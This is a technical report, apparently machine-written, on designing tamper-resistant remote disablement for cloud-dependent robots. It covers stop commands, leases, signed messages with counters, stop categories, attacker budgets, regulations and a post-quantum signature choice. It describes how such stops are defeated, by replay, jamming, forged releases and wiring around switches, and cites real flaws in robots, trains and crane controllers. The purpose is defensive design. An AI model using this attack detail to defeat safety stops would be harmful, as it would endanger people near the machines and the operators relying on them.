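# Tamper resistance of remote disablement mechanisms for cloud-dependent robots

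## Remote disablement and how it can be defeated

Remote disablement means stopping a robot from a distance and keeping it stopped until someone with authority releases it. An operator may want to disable a stolen robot, one that has begun to move dangerously, or a whole fleet after engineers find a serious software flaw. Carmakers and phone makers have sold comparable locks for years, and people have been defeating them for about as long. Tamper resistance is how well such a lock keeps working when someone tries to defeat it.

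A cloud-dependent robot relies on computers it reaches over a network for planning or some other function. Switching off those computers may not stop the robot immediately, because the parts that move it are on board and some designs let them keep running for a while after the computers stop responding.

### The path of one instruction

Suppose a warehouse worker asks a humanoid robot to fetch the grey box from shelf four. The request goes to a fleet server, which keeps track of the robots, their tasks and who may command them. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes what such a server does for one ground robot. It combines the user's words with a description of the scene from the cameras and sends both to a hosted model, an AI model that runs on a provider's servers. The model returns a plan. The server matches each step to a skill the robot has,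 then sends commands over a wireless link. The paper treats the model as untrusted because its plan may be unsafe or manipulated, which is a good reason not to rely on the model to stop the robot.

Google offers a hosted model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls the robot's "high-level brain". Developers declare the robot's controls to the model as tools, which are functions it can call by name (Google, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). One of these tools may be a vision-language-action model, a second AI model that turns camera images and words into movements. This second model can run in the cloud, on a machine near the robot or on the robot itself.

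The robot's onboard computer receives the command and calculates a target position for each joint. A real-time controller, a processor that must finish every calculation by a fixed deadline, compares the target with the joint's actual position and computes the force needed. Electronics called the motor drive then supply the motor with the current to produce that force. The battery has its own controller, which monitors charge and temperature and can disconnect the cells. The motor drive and the battery controller are the natural enforcement points, meaning the components that actually prevent motion, because the motor does not turn without current, whatever commands the software sends.

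Timing decides which of these parts can run off the robot. *SENTINEL* (2025) steers a Unitree G1 humanoid from a graphics processor off the robot. The processor and the robot exchange data every 20 milliseconds, the onboard controller runs every 5 milliseconds, and the link adds only about 2 milliseconds of delay. Remote servers usually leave less time to spare. The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) gives the example of two robot arms that a cloud processor steers ten times a second. The model's computation takes 70 to 80 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle, which leaves 20 to 30 for the camera images and the network trip. *vla.cpp* (2026) tested one industrial arm on four computing set-ups and found round trips from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds.

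A humanoid would fall if it had to wait three and a half seconds for a balance correction, so balance, motor control and battery protection stay on board. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for cloud-controlled machines in general: stabilisation works in milliseconds, safety supervision in seconds and optimisation in minutes, and the fast safety-critical loops usually need authority on or near the machine.

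How a robot responds to losing the cloud depends on its design. The arm in *vla.cpp* receives 25 movements at a time, executes them at 20 a second and then waits for the next batch, so a cut link leaves it at most 1.25 seconds of queued motion. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) also has the cloud send movements several steps ahead, but a verifier near the robot checks each one and blocks execution on a safety violation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, built a controller that never waits. It combines the latest guidance received from the cloud, however old, with what the camera sees now. With one second of added delay, their arm still completed 8 of 10 pick-and-place trials in a static scene and 7 of 10 in a changing one, while an older approach they also tested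 completed none. The trials delayed the cloud's guidance but did not end it, so they do not show how long such a robot would do useful work alone. They do show that designing a robot to tolerate a poor network, as customers want, makes it less likely to halt when it loses the cloud.

### Four ways to disable a robot

An operator can send a stop command, which orders the robot into a stopped state, such as sitting down with its motors unpowered. This method is quick and precise, but it requires a working connection to the robot when the command is sent.

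A lease is a signed permission to operate that expires at a set time unless someone renews it, so the operator can disable the robot without sending it a command.

The operator or a supplier can also withdraw a service that the robot needs, such as its maps, its account on the fleet server or the hosted model that plans for it. The effect depends on what the robot can do without the service. Parada describes a version of Google's action model that runs entirely on the robot, for places with no connection. A robot with that model on board loses much less when the service is withdrawn.

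Lastly, a switch at the robot's battery or motor drive can cut power. This counts as remote disablement when a distant authority can trigger the switch and hold it open, preferably by a path that does not run through the main computer. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on AI, places the power supply and the motors in the lowest of four layers and calls that layer the last line of defence against physical harm. Cutting power creates its own hazard, since a legged robot may fall.

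Unlike remote disablement, a robot's red emergency button is meant for anyone nearby, and nobody should have to prove who they are while a machine is crushing a colleague's hand. Some makers go further and publish their robots' physical weak points. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) that Satyress, a Californian company, tells the public that piercing the air reservoirs of its four-legged rescue robot will stop it. Only someone physically present can misuse such controls, but a remote command could come from anywhere on the internet, so the robot must check who sent it. Remote disablement must also resist tampering by the person standing next to the robot, who can usually reset an emergency button and may be the thief the operator wants to stop.

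### Keys, signatures and trusted hardware

Robots usually check who sent a message by using a pair of mathematically related numbers called keys. The operator guards the secret key and puts the public key in every robot. The operator uses the message and the secret key to compute a digital signature, a short string attached to the message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature for this exact message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. The public key cannot make signatures, so a thief who extracts it from a stolen robot cannot use it to command the others.

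A signature proves where a message came from but not when it was sent. In a replay, an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Last month's order releasing a robot from its stopped state still carries a valid signature today, so a robot that checks only the signature would obey it. The message also needs something that makes it valid only once, such as a counter that always goes up.

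All of this assumes that the program doing the checking is the one the maker wrote. The root of trust is the small piece of hardware or fixed code whose correctness every other check relies on. When a robot with secure boot powers up, the root of trust verifies the signature on the first program. That program verifies the next, and so on until the whole system has started, and any program that fails its check does not run. Secure boot keeps out altered software, but it doesn't catch mistakes in software the maker signed. The root of trust can contain mistakes too. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, from the British news site Modern Robotics & A.I. (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude models recently found a flaw, since patched, in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips.

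The mathematics behind the signatures has also become less certain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 US security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to methods that resist quantum computers, and to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used for signing software. Days later, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the claim in its title from a report by the news site Axios. A robot may work for ten years with its public key and checking code fixed in a chip. If the signature method fails in that time and nobody can update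 the chip, the maker has to replace hardware across the fleet, and the NSA's warning mentions this cost.

### Four kinds of attack

Spoofing means making a robot accept a forged or replayed message as genuine. If the robot checks nothing, an attacker doesn't even need to forge a message. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes such a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Its control system did not require a login, so anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Letting anyone press an emergency stop button is sensible when only people in the room can reach it, but over radio the same rule lets an attacker trigger the stop from the other side of a wall.

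Severance is the accidental or deliberate cutting of the link between a robot and those authorized to disable it. The Vision 60 is vulnerable to this too. An attacker on its local network could cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. Spain's cyber security agency, which published the flaws, knew of no fix. A router failure can also cut the link, so a lost connection alone does not show whether there was an attack.

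In device capture, the attacker gains control of the robot's hardware or software. The researcher Olivier Laflamme showed in August 2026 that Unitree's G1 humanoid accepted Bluetooth setup messages from anyone in range. He also showed that a Unitree cloud service released a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Together with other flaws, these missing checks let an outsider take control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. The attacker could then block any stop command that depended on that computer. Unitree had already added the ownership check in July, and in September it released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack.

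Authority capture is control of the keys, accounts or people that can disable robots. The attacker does not need to forge commands, because the commands are genuine in every respect the robot can check. A flaw in Shark's cloud service for robot vacuums came close to allowing this. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to the service, but the service did not restrict the certificate's use to that vacuum, so it could be used to command others in the same region. The researcher who found the flaw demonstrated it on two vacuums he had bought, and Shark fixed it on its servers in July 2026.

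Most published flaws allow attacks from a distance. In a new public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software, 897 of 1,134 assessed records allow attack over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require touching the hardware. These figures are relevant to outsiders trying to break in, but they are a poor guide to what a thief or an owner trying to prevent disablement could do, because both have physical possession of the robot and as much time as they like.

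The attacks bear differently on the four ways of disabling a robot:

| Way of disabling | What could keep the robot running | What could stop it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Blocking the message, or capturing the computer that obeys it | Forging or replaying a command, or stealing the key |
| Lapsed lease | Forging a renewal, or tampering with the robot's clock | Blocking renewals |
| Withdrawn service | Supplying a substitute, such as a model on board | Blocking the service, or capturing the account |
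| Power cut at the machine | Wiring around the switch | Capturing whatever triggers the switch |

### False stops and failed stops

Each column of the table leads to a different error. A false stop disables a robot that should have kept working, such as a hospital delivery robot that halts in a corridor with a patient's medicine because the provider's servers have gone down. A failed stop leaves a robot running when it should have been disabled, such as a stolen security robot that keeps walking because the thief has blocked its antenna.

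Measures that prevent false stops tend to make failed stops more likely, and vice versa, most visibly when the link drops. Anyone with a jammer can cause a false stop in a robot that fails closed (stops when it loses contact) or a failed stop in one that fails open (keeps going). Adding a delay before the robot stops only shifts the balance between the two errors. If the arm in *vla.cpp* had been set to shut down after one second without an answer, it would have done so on the slowest set-up, where answers took more than three and a half seconds with no attack under way. A five-second limit would have prevented that shutdown, but it would also let a robot like the one Peng and colleagues built, which does not pause for the cloud, keep moving for five seconds after someone cut the link.

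Rules about who may order a stop involve the same trade-off between preventing forged stops and keeping legitimate ones available. Suppose two officers each hold a key, each is unreachable 5% of the time, and each has a 1% chance per year of having the key stolen, with all these events independent. If either officer can order a stop alone, nobody is available to do so 0.25% of the time, and the chance that a thief gets a usable key is about 2% per year. If both must sign, the chance that a thief can forge a stop falls about 200-fold, to 0.01% per year, but a stop cannot be ordered 9.75% of the time, which is 39 times as often.

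Some improvements avoid the trade-off between preventing wrongful shutdowns and ensuring that genuine ones work. Checking signatures keeps out forged commands and blocks almost no genuine ones. Adding a second radio link on a different network makes accidental loss of contact rarer and gives an attacker more to block. Once a designer has made these improvements, the remaining choice depends on what the robot is used for. An unnecessary stop does little harm if the robot is a vacuum cleaner, but a robot helping to lift a patient could injure them if it suddenly went limp.

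## Deciding what "disabled" means, how fast, and against whom

The requirement "The operator can disable any robot remotely" is too vague to build or test because it doesn't specify what a disabled robot should do, how quickly it must stop or who might try to prevent the shutdown. Engineers need those answers before they choose keys, radios or switches. For example, a robot that must stop within seconds needs a live connection, but a lease, which is permission to operate that expires unless renewed, is enough if the robot may take a day to stop.

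Take an operator with 1,000 four-legged delivery robots that carry parcels from neighbourhood depots to people's doors. Each robot balances and avoids obstacles using its own computer, and a hosted model plans its work. The operator might set these targets:

- A connected robot reaches its stopped state within 5 seconds of an authorised order.
- An unreachable robot reaches it within 24 hours of the order.
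- The fleet has at most one false stop per 10,000 robot-days, and no single fault or stolen key can falsely stop more than 50 robots.

### What the robot does when it stops

Cutting power works for a wheeled cart on a level floor, which rolls a short way and stops. A walking humanoid would fall, and the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. A drone that lost power at 60 metres would hit the ground at about 34 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still, according to IEEE's 2025 report on humanoids.

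IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, summarises them:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

According to *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, machines may use stop categories 0 and 1 to stop in case of danger, but not category 2. Category 2 is also a poor choice for remote disablement because it leaves the motors powered, so the robot needs only a new command to move again.

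A Category 1 stop suits most robots, but its tamper resistance depends on what triggers the power cut. Universal Robots describes it as cutting power once the robot has stopped. If the main computer decides when the robot has stopped, an attacker who controls that computer can prevent the cut by never reporting it. Wenglor describes it as cutting power after a time delay, which a separate timer can enforce regardless of what the computer reports. The delay is about one second on ABB's IRC5 controller for robot arms, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. A legged robot needs a longer delay so that it can sit down, but the delay must still have a limit.

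A wheeled robot should brake to a standstill and then lose motor power. Without power it might roll away on a slope, so some makers leave the motors on. According to ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, pressing the emergency button on the wheeled AntBot stops its drive motors but keeps them holding the robot in place. The motors can hold only until the battery runs down, and a stolen robot may stay disabled for weeks, so it needs brakes that springs clamp shut when the power fails.

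A four-legged robot should stop walking, lower its body to the ground and then lose motor power. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, written for its four-legged RBQ, advises users to allow for up to about 1 metre of travel before the robot stops on flat ground, and more on slopes. Another option is to lock the joints. Satyress gives its four-legged rescue robot fail-safe brakes and pin locks for this purpose, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’*. Locked legs can hold up a machine with four feet on the ground, but a humanoid that locked its joints in mid-stride could topple with its body rigid. If it were 1.7 metres tall, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid should finish its step and then kneel or sit before the power goes off.

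A drone counts as stopped when it is on the ground with its propellers still, so its stop command is an order to land. Descending from 60 metres at 3 metres per second takes 20 seconds, and flying to a clear site first takes longer. A five-second target would make sense only for beginning the descent. Cutting power in the air is a last resort for a drone that is heading towards people but still over empty ground.

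The robot may also be carrying something. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires makers to ensure that nothing a machine is holding falls or flies off, even when the power or network fails. A spring or screw can keep a gripper closed without power. But the gripper might be holding someone's arm, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, does not allow an emergency stop to impair functions that release trapped people. A gripper should therefore stay closed without power but let a bystander open it by hand. A robot lifting a patient should hold its position until a carer can lower the patient manually, and a drone should land with its parcel attached.

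The delivery robots carry parcels in a closed box, which avoids most of this difficulty. When disabled, a robot sits on the ground with its motors unpowered and its warning lights on, and a small radio stays on to receive the release signal. Restarting the robot or replacing its battery must not end this state. The robot sits down wherever it is, even on a pedestrian crossing. It does not walk to the kerb first, though that would be better for traffic, because walking there would rely on navigation software that might be the reason for the stop.

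### Who might try to defeat it

Attackers differ in how close they can get to the robot and how much they can spend. Getting close is easy. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *SoK* that humanoids work outside secured sites, where people can walk up to them, and the same is true of a delivery robot on a pavement. The budgets below are rough guesses for the delivery fleet.

| Attacker | Access | Budget | What they can do |
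|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | One stolen robot | Hundreds of dollars | Block the antenna, swap parts, follow published unlocking instructions |
| Owner who wants the lock off | Their own robot, its manuals and a customer login | Up to the price of the robot | Everything a thief can do, refuse updates, hire a specialist |
| Insider | Keys, staff accounts or source code | Almost nothing | Send genuine commands, release stolen robots, plant a flaw |
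| Criminal group | Several purchased robots, and the operator's network from outside | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Find new flaws, sell an unlocking tool, stop the fleet for ransom |
| State | Any of the above, plus suppliers and phone networks | No practical limit | Compel companies to help, alter parts before delivery, take chips apart in a laboratory |

An attacker's budget is a poor guide to the danger they pose, since insiders spend the least and have some of the best access. The cost of an attack also varies with the robot. Surve and colleagues scored three humanoid robots' defences against 39 known attacks, and the scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

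Against a thief, the lock only has to cost more to break than the thief would gain. Suppose a stolen robot sells for $5,000 unlocked and $500 as parts, so that unlocking it adds $4,500. If that takes $6,000 of laboratory work on each robot, few thieves will bother. But if a criminal group can spend $200,000 once on a method that works on every robot, it makes a profit from the 45th robot onwards. The operator should therefore make sure that unlocking one robot doesn't help anyone unlock the next.

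An owner or lessee may be willing to spend more to defeat the lock than a thief would. For example, a shop that leases a robot from the operator and disputes its bill would want the machine working again, and it has a customer account and no need to hurry. A lock that withstands a determined owner or lessee should also withstand an ordinary thief.

Criminals can also make money from false stops. If each robot earns $200 a day, stopping all 1,000 costs the operator $200,000 a day, which gives it a reason to pay a ransom. An insider could cause the same damage with a single genuine command, so the operator should design against both kinds of attacker, even though neither needs to touch a robot.

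States are harder to plan for. When the US government announced restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots in July 2026, officials warned that foreign adversaries could use networked robots to interfere with operations remotely. The delivery operator should try to prevent a state from stopping the whole fleet. But a state laboratory that captures one robot will probably get it working again, and preventing that would cost more than the robot is worth.

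### What the rules require

None of the main rules requires full remote disablement, which means stopping a robot from a distance and keeping it stopped despite resistance, though the EU's rules come closest.

ISO 13850 requires a stop that a person can trigger by hand with a single action, but does not require one that works from a distance. The stop must hold until someone deliberately resets the device, and resetting must not restart the machine. But a thief can reset the device as easily as a worker can. The standard has been under periodic review since October 2025, according to ISO.

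The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025 (*Robotics*, 2025), excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can reach, so it doesn't cover the delivery fleet. It lists emergency stops, protective stops (which safety sensors can trigger) and normal stops, but none of its requirement headings mentions a remote stop. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements only where they affect the safety of industrial robots. ISO 25785-1, a separate committee draft in the *Robotics* series, covers self-balancing robots, also only in industrial settings.

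The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes aircraft and machines built for the military or police, but a delivery robot on legs appears to fall within it. "Where relevant", a machine that moves autonomously must let a remote supervisor stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The regulation's rules for remote-controlled machines also cover forged commands and lost links. These machines must respond only to their intended control units, and must stop automatically if an expected signal doesn't arrive within a set time.

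The regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, and its control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Since the supervisor's stop is a safety requirement, the software behind it presumably needs this protection too. The regulation does not specify how much protection is adequate against someone who has stolen the machine or who owns it.

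The supervisor's stop may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, so on a literal reading a thief could block it by covering the cameras. The operator therefore has good reason to build remote disablement as a separate function that needs no camera.

The regulation also requires that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, which affects the 24-hour target. It defines supervision as "non permanent", which allows some gaps, but it sets no maximum length for them. An operator in the EU may therefore have to make robots pause much sooner than 24 hours after losing contact and let them resume when the link returns. The 24-hour limit would then apply to full disablement, which only the operator can lift.

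More EU requirements are coming. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 amendment places the rules for high-risk AI in machinery solely in the Machinery Regulation and leaves the European Commission to write them.

China's humanoid ethics standard is at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a plan to write a mandatory standard and invited comments on the plan. The standard would require each robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter, according to 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The code is meant for tracing incidents to whoever is responsible, as Stan (2026) explains in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. 周 and 张 mention a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode, but no remote or local stop for its movement. Eight related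 standards will cover subjects such as mechanical safety, cryptography and whole-machine management, so a stop requirement could still appear in one of them.

A fixed identity would help with disablement anyway, because the operator has to address a stop command to the right robot, and a thief who could change a robot's identity could pass it off as one that nobody had reported stolen.

China's science ministry issued broader guidelines on research and development of intelligent robots on 30 November. They call for manual intervention so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Either a button on the robot or a remote command would seem to satisfy this.

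### How to choose the figures

The five-second limit runs from when the fleet server receives an authorised order, so it excludes the time people take to decide. The operator can find the shortest practical limit by adding up the steps. For example, the server might take 0.5 seconds to prepare and send the command, the mobile network up to 1.5 seconds to deliver it, including one retry, and the robot 0.5 seconds to check it. If the robot then takes 1 second to stop walking and 1.5 seconds to sit down, the total is up to 5 seconds.

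The operator should then ask what the robot could do in that time. At 1.5 metres per second, it walks 3.75 metres before it begins to stop. Adding the 1 metre that Rainbow Robotics advises for its own robot gives 4.75 metres. That distance is acceptable for a stolen robot or a software recall, but not for a robot about to walk into a child. Onboard obstacle detection and the emergency button have to prevent that collision.

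"Connected" needs a definition too. A robot could count as connected if it answered the server within the two seconds before the order. Without such a rule, the operator could classify every robot that missed the deadline as unreachable, so none would count as a failure.

The limit on false stops depends on how many call-outs the operator's staff can handle. Suppose falls, flat batteries and other ordinary problems already require staff to go out to one robot in 100 each day, or ten in a fleet of 1,000. One false stop per 10,000 robot-days would add one call-out every ten days, an increase of 1%. A much stricter limit would save little work and might lead engineers to make choices that let genuine stops fail. The count includes every robot that enters the stopped state without good reason, but not one that pauses to wait for a slow plan and then resumes by itself.

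The limit on false stops is an average of about 36 a year, so a single mistake that stopped all 1,000 robots would use up 27 years' allowance. The target therefore also sets a ceiling of 50 robots for any one fault or stolen key. Five vans could collect roughly that many in a day, at ten robots each.

The 24-hour limit has to keep false stops within the yearly allowance while giving a thief as little time as possible. The delivery robots return each night to depots with wired connections, so a robot that has been out of contact for a full day has probably missed a nightly return. Suppose the operator's records show that each robot loses contact for more than 4 hours about once a year, but for more than 24 hours only once in 50 years. A 4-hour limit would cause about 1,000 false stops a year across the fleet, while a 24-hour limit would cause about 20, leaving some of the allowance for other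 errors. A one-week limit would cause even fewer, but would give the thief a week to sell a robot that still works.

The disadvantage of a 24-hour limit is clearest in a recall. If 2% of the fleet is out of contact when engineers discover a dangerous fault, 20 robots may keep walking, some of them for most of a day. The operator would have to send people to find them. If the likely faults are too dangerous to allow this, the operator needs a shorter limit and must accept more false stops.

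## Protecting the stop command against forgery

A robot that must stop within five seconds of an order cannot check with its operator whether the order is genuine, so the message must contain everything the robot needs to verify it.

### What goes in the message

Five fields are enough:

| Field | Example | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Robot 0417 | Use an order meant for one robot on another |
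| Action | Stop | Turn a stop into a release |
| Counter | 58 | Record an order and send it again |
| Expiry time | 14:05 today | Hold an order back and deliver it next month |
| Signature | Computed from the other four fields | Write an order from scratch, or alter a real one |

A stop command can be addressed to a group, so that one message stops many robots. The delivery operator has decided that no stolen key may stop more than 50 robots, so its fleet of 1,000 needs at least 20 groups, each with its own key. Recalling the whole fleet then takes at least 20 messages.

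A stop command needs an expiry time as well as a counter, because the counter only catches the second delivery of a message. Suppose an attacker blocks a stop command and sends it to the robot a month later, when the problem that prompted it has gone away. The command would pass the counter check because the robot has never received it, and the robot would stop in the middle of a delivery. An expiry time a few minutes after the command is issued prevents this. If the robot is out of contact, the server can issue a new command every minute or so, with a new counter and expiry time, until the robot replies.

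The signature should also cover a fixed label such as "disablement order, version 1". Otherwise, if the same key also signs delivery schedules, for example, an attacker might find a signed schedule whose bytes also make a valid release. The message doesn't have to include the label, because both ends already have it.

### What the robot checks

The robot can run the quick checks first, so that a flood of junk messages doesn't tie up its processor:

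1. The message has the right length and names this robot or its group.
2. The action is one the robot knows.
3. The expiry time has not passed.
4. The counter is higher than the last one the robot accepted for that recipient.
5. The signature is valid under the public key stored in the robot.

The robot must store the new counter only after verifying the signature. Otherwise, anyone could send an unsigned message with the highest possible counter, and the robot would then reject every genuine order as out of date. The robot also needs separate counters for orders addressed to it alone and orders addressed to its group. With a shared counter, if order 60 to the group arrived before order 59 to the robot alone, the robot would reject order 59.

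Once the robot has verified the command's signature, it writes the counter and a "disabled" flag to permanent memory in a single operation, then begins to stop. If it stored the counter first and lost power before storing the flag, it would restart as normal and reject any repeat of the command as a replay. The robot reads the flag at every startup before powering its motors, so it stays disabled after a restart.

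The expiry check depends on the robot's clock, which may be wrong. If the clock is a day fast, every genuine stop command appears to have expired. A robot that detects that its clock is unreliable should therefore ignore the expiry time on a stop command and rely on the counter. At worst, it will obey a delayed stop command that is no longer wanted. The robot should not ignore the expiry time on a release command.

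### What the robot sends back

The operator needs to know that the stop command worked, so the robot sends a reply signed with its own secret key. The reply contains the robot's identity, the counter of the command it is answering and the state the robot has reached. Without the signature, an attacker could block the command and send a false confirmation, and the operator would stop looking for a robot that was still walking. The counter prevents an attacker from doing the same with a confirmation recorded from an earlier stop.

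The robot should reply to a stop command twice. It sends the first reply when the command passes its checks, so that the server can stop resending the command, and the second when the motor drive measures no current in the motors. If neither reply arrives, the cause may simply be poor reception. If only the first arrives, the robot accepted the command but didn't carry it out, which suggests a broken part or a compromised computer, and the operator should send someone at once.

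### Why a release should need stronger proof

If someone forges a stop for one delivery robot, the operator has to send someone out to it, but a forged release gives a thief a working robot, worth $4,500 more than a disabled one on the earlier figures. A stop has to work in seconds, while a release can usually wait an hour, so the operator can protect releases with checks that would be too slow for a stop.

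One such check is to require signatures from two people. In the earlier example, requiring both officers meant that nobody could act 9.75% of the time. That is a poor result for a stop, but it would only delay a release.

The robot can also tie each release to one stop. When it enters the stopped state, it picks a random number, includes it in its reply, and then accepts only a release containing that number. It will therefore reject a release recorded during an earlier stop or signed in advance by an insider, even if a thief has reset its clock. For the same reason, a release should name a single robot, not a group. After a recall, the server can prepare 1,000 separate releases for the two officers to approve together.

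Requiring two officers to release stopped robots makes false stops last longer, and a criminal demanding a ransom gains from every hour of delay. A stop therefore still needs a valid signature, even though it needs less proof than a release.

### Stop signals that anyone could send

Several industries have built radio stop functions without these checks, and some still rely on them.

Drivers and signallers on Polish railways can send a signal called radio-stop when they see danger, which makes every train in range brake. The receivers on the trains do not authenticate the sender. In August 2023 outsiders sent the signal and halted about 20 trains near Szczecin in one night, and more halts followed elsewhere over the next few days. The railway said passengers were not in danger. Poland was already planning to replace the old radios with a digital railway network on which devices must authenticate.

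American freight trains have a similar weakness with a worse possible result. A device on the last wagon exchanges messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory from the US cyber security agency, an attacker could send the device brake commands that stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. This is possible because the messages rely on a checksum, a number computed from the message to catch transmission errors, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025), the flaw's entry in the database of Spain's cyber security agency. Computing a checksum requires no secret, so anyone can produce a correct one for a forged message.

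The industry had known about the problem for 20 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. The flaw is in a shared standard, which makes it hard for any one company to fix. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, says that no software fix is planned and that it cannot offer countermeasures for its own products. An earlier version of CISA's notice, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), reported that the Association of American Railroads was pursuing replacement equipment and protocols. A robot maker that controls both the server and the robot could fix such a flaw more easily because it can change both together.

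In January 2019, researchers at the security company Trend Micro reported the same flaw in radio remote controllers from seven makers, used for cranes and other heavy machines. The receivers accepted recorded messages as new ones, including emergency stops, so an attacker could keep a machine stopped for as long as they liked. Several makers have since issued corrected firmware, but these controllers stay in use for many years and somebody has to update each one. The Machinery Regulation's rule on intended control units should keep the flaw out of new machines sold in the EU from January 2027.

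The Vision 60 is a new robot, but it has security flaws also found in older ones. Besides the missing login, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes two flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. The app does not verify who is joining a session, so an attacker with an altered copy of the app can take part unnoticed while the real operator is connected. It also does not protect its messages cryptographically, so an attacker on the local network can change them and lock the operator out.

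Signed commands with counters would prevent the forgery, but they would not help an operator whose genuine stop command never reaches the robot. This is one reason to combine stop commands with a lease. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) records an earlier serious flaw in the same robot, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and notes that people can connect to the robot remotely over 4G as well as Wi-Fi.

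Missing checks of this kind are common. The new database of robot weaknesses has 255 records specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could use 167 of them over a network without a login or any user action, and that only 127 have a confirmed fix.

### Should a robot ever obey an unsigned stop?

The designers of Poland's signal had a good reason to leave it unauthenticated. A signaller who sees two trains on the same track has seconds to act, and every check adds a way for the command to fail. An expired key or a clock that has drifted could block a genuine stop. Halting twenty trains is a nuisance compared with a collision that could kill dozens of people. On this view, stopping unnecessarily is the safer error, so a machine should obey a stop command from anyone.

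The argument for accepting unsigned stop commands is weaker when stopping is itself dangerous or when one person can stop many machines. Sudden braking can be hazardous on a long freight train, and a delivery robot may stop on a pedestrian crossing. If an unsigned message over the internet could stop the delivery fleet, anyone online could cost the operator $200,000 a day. An attacker can also prolong the stop by sending the command repeatedly, as the crane controllers show.

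An unsigned stop is easiest to defend when it works only at close range and expires automatically. For example, the operator could give traffic wardens a handset that pauses any robot within 30 metres for one minute. To prevent an attacker from keeping a robot paused indefinitely, the robot might accept only five such pauses an hour. But an attacker could use up all five, and the robot would ignore a warden who needed a sixth.

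The delivery robots already have an emergency button, so the handset would add little. The handset would be more useful for a crane, where nobody may be able to reach a button in time. In either case, an order that keeps a robot stopped until the operator releases it should require a signature.

### Which signatures may not last

A robot sold in 2027 may still be working in 2042, so the method used to sign its stop commands has to withstand 15 years of new mathematical attacks and faster computers.

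Until recently, the obvious choice for signing stop commands was Ed25519, which produces signatures of only 64 bytes. Its security depends on a problem about elliptic curves being hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve it, but nobody has built one yet, so many designers thought they could wait to replace Ed25519.

The US warning of 2 December 2026 makes waiting harder to justify, because the NSA's list of methods to remove includes Ed25519's family. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, like the one Ed25519 uses, "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda notes that the NSA still allows two methods as stopgaps: P-384, which is a larger curve, and RSA, an older method based on multiplying large primes.

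Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the same list could have appeared without a new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been in a briefing on the matter and took a broader view than either. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

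Three days after the warning, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027.

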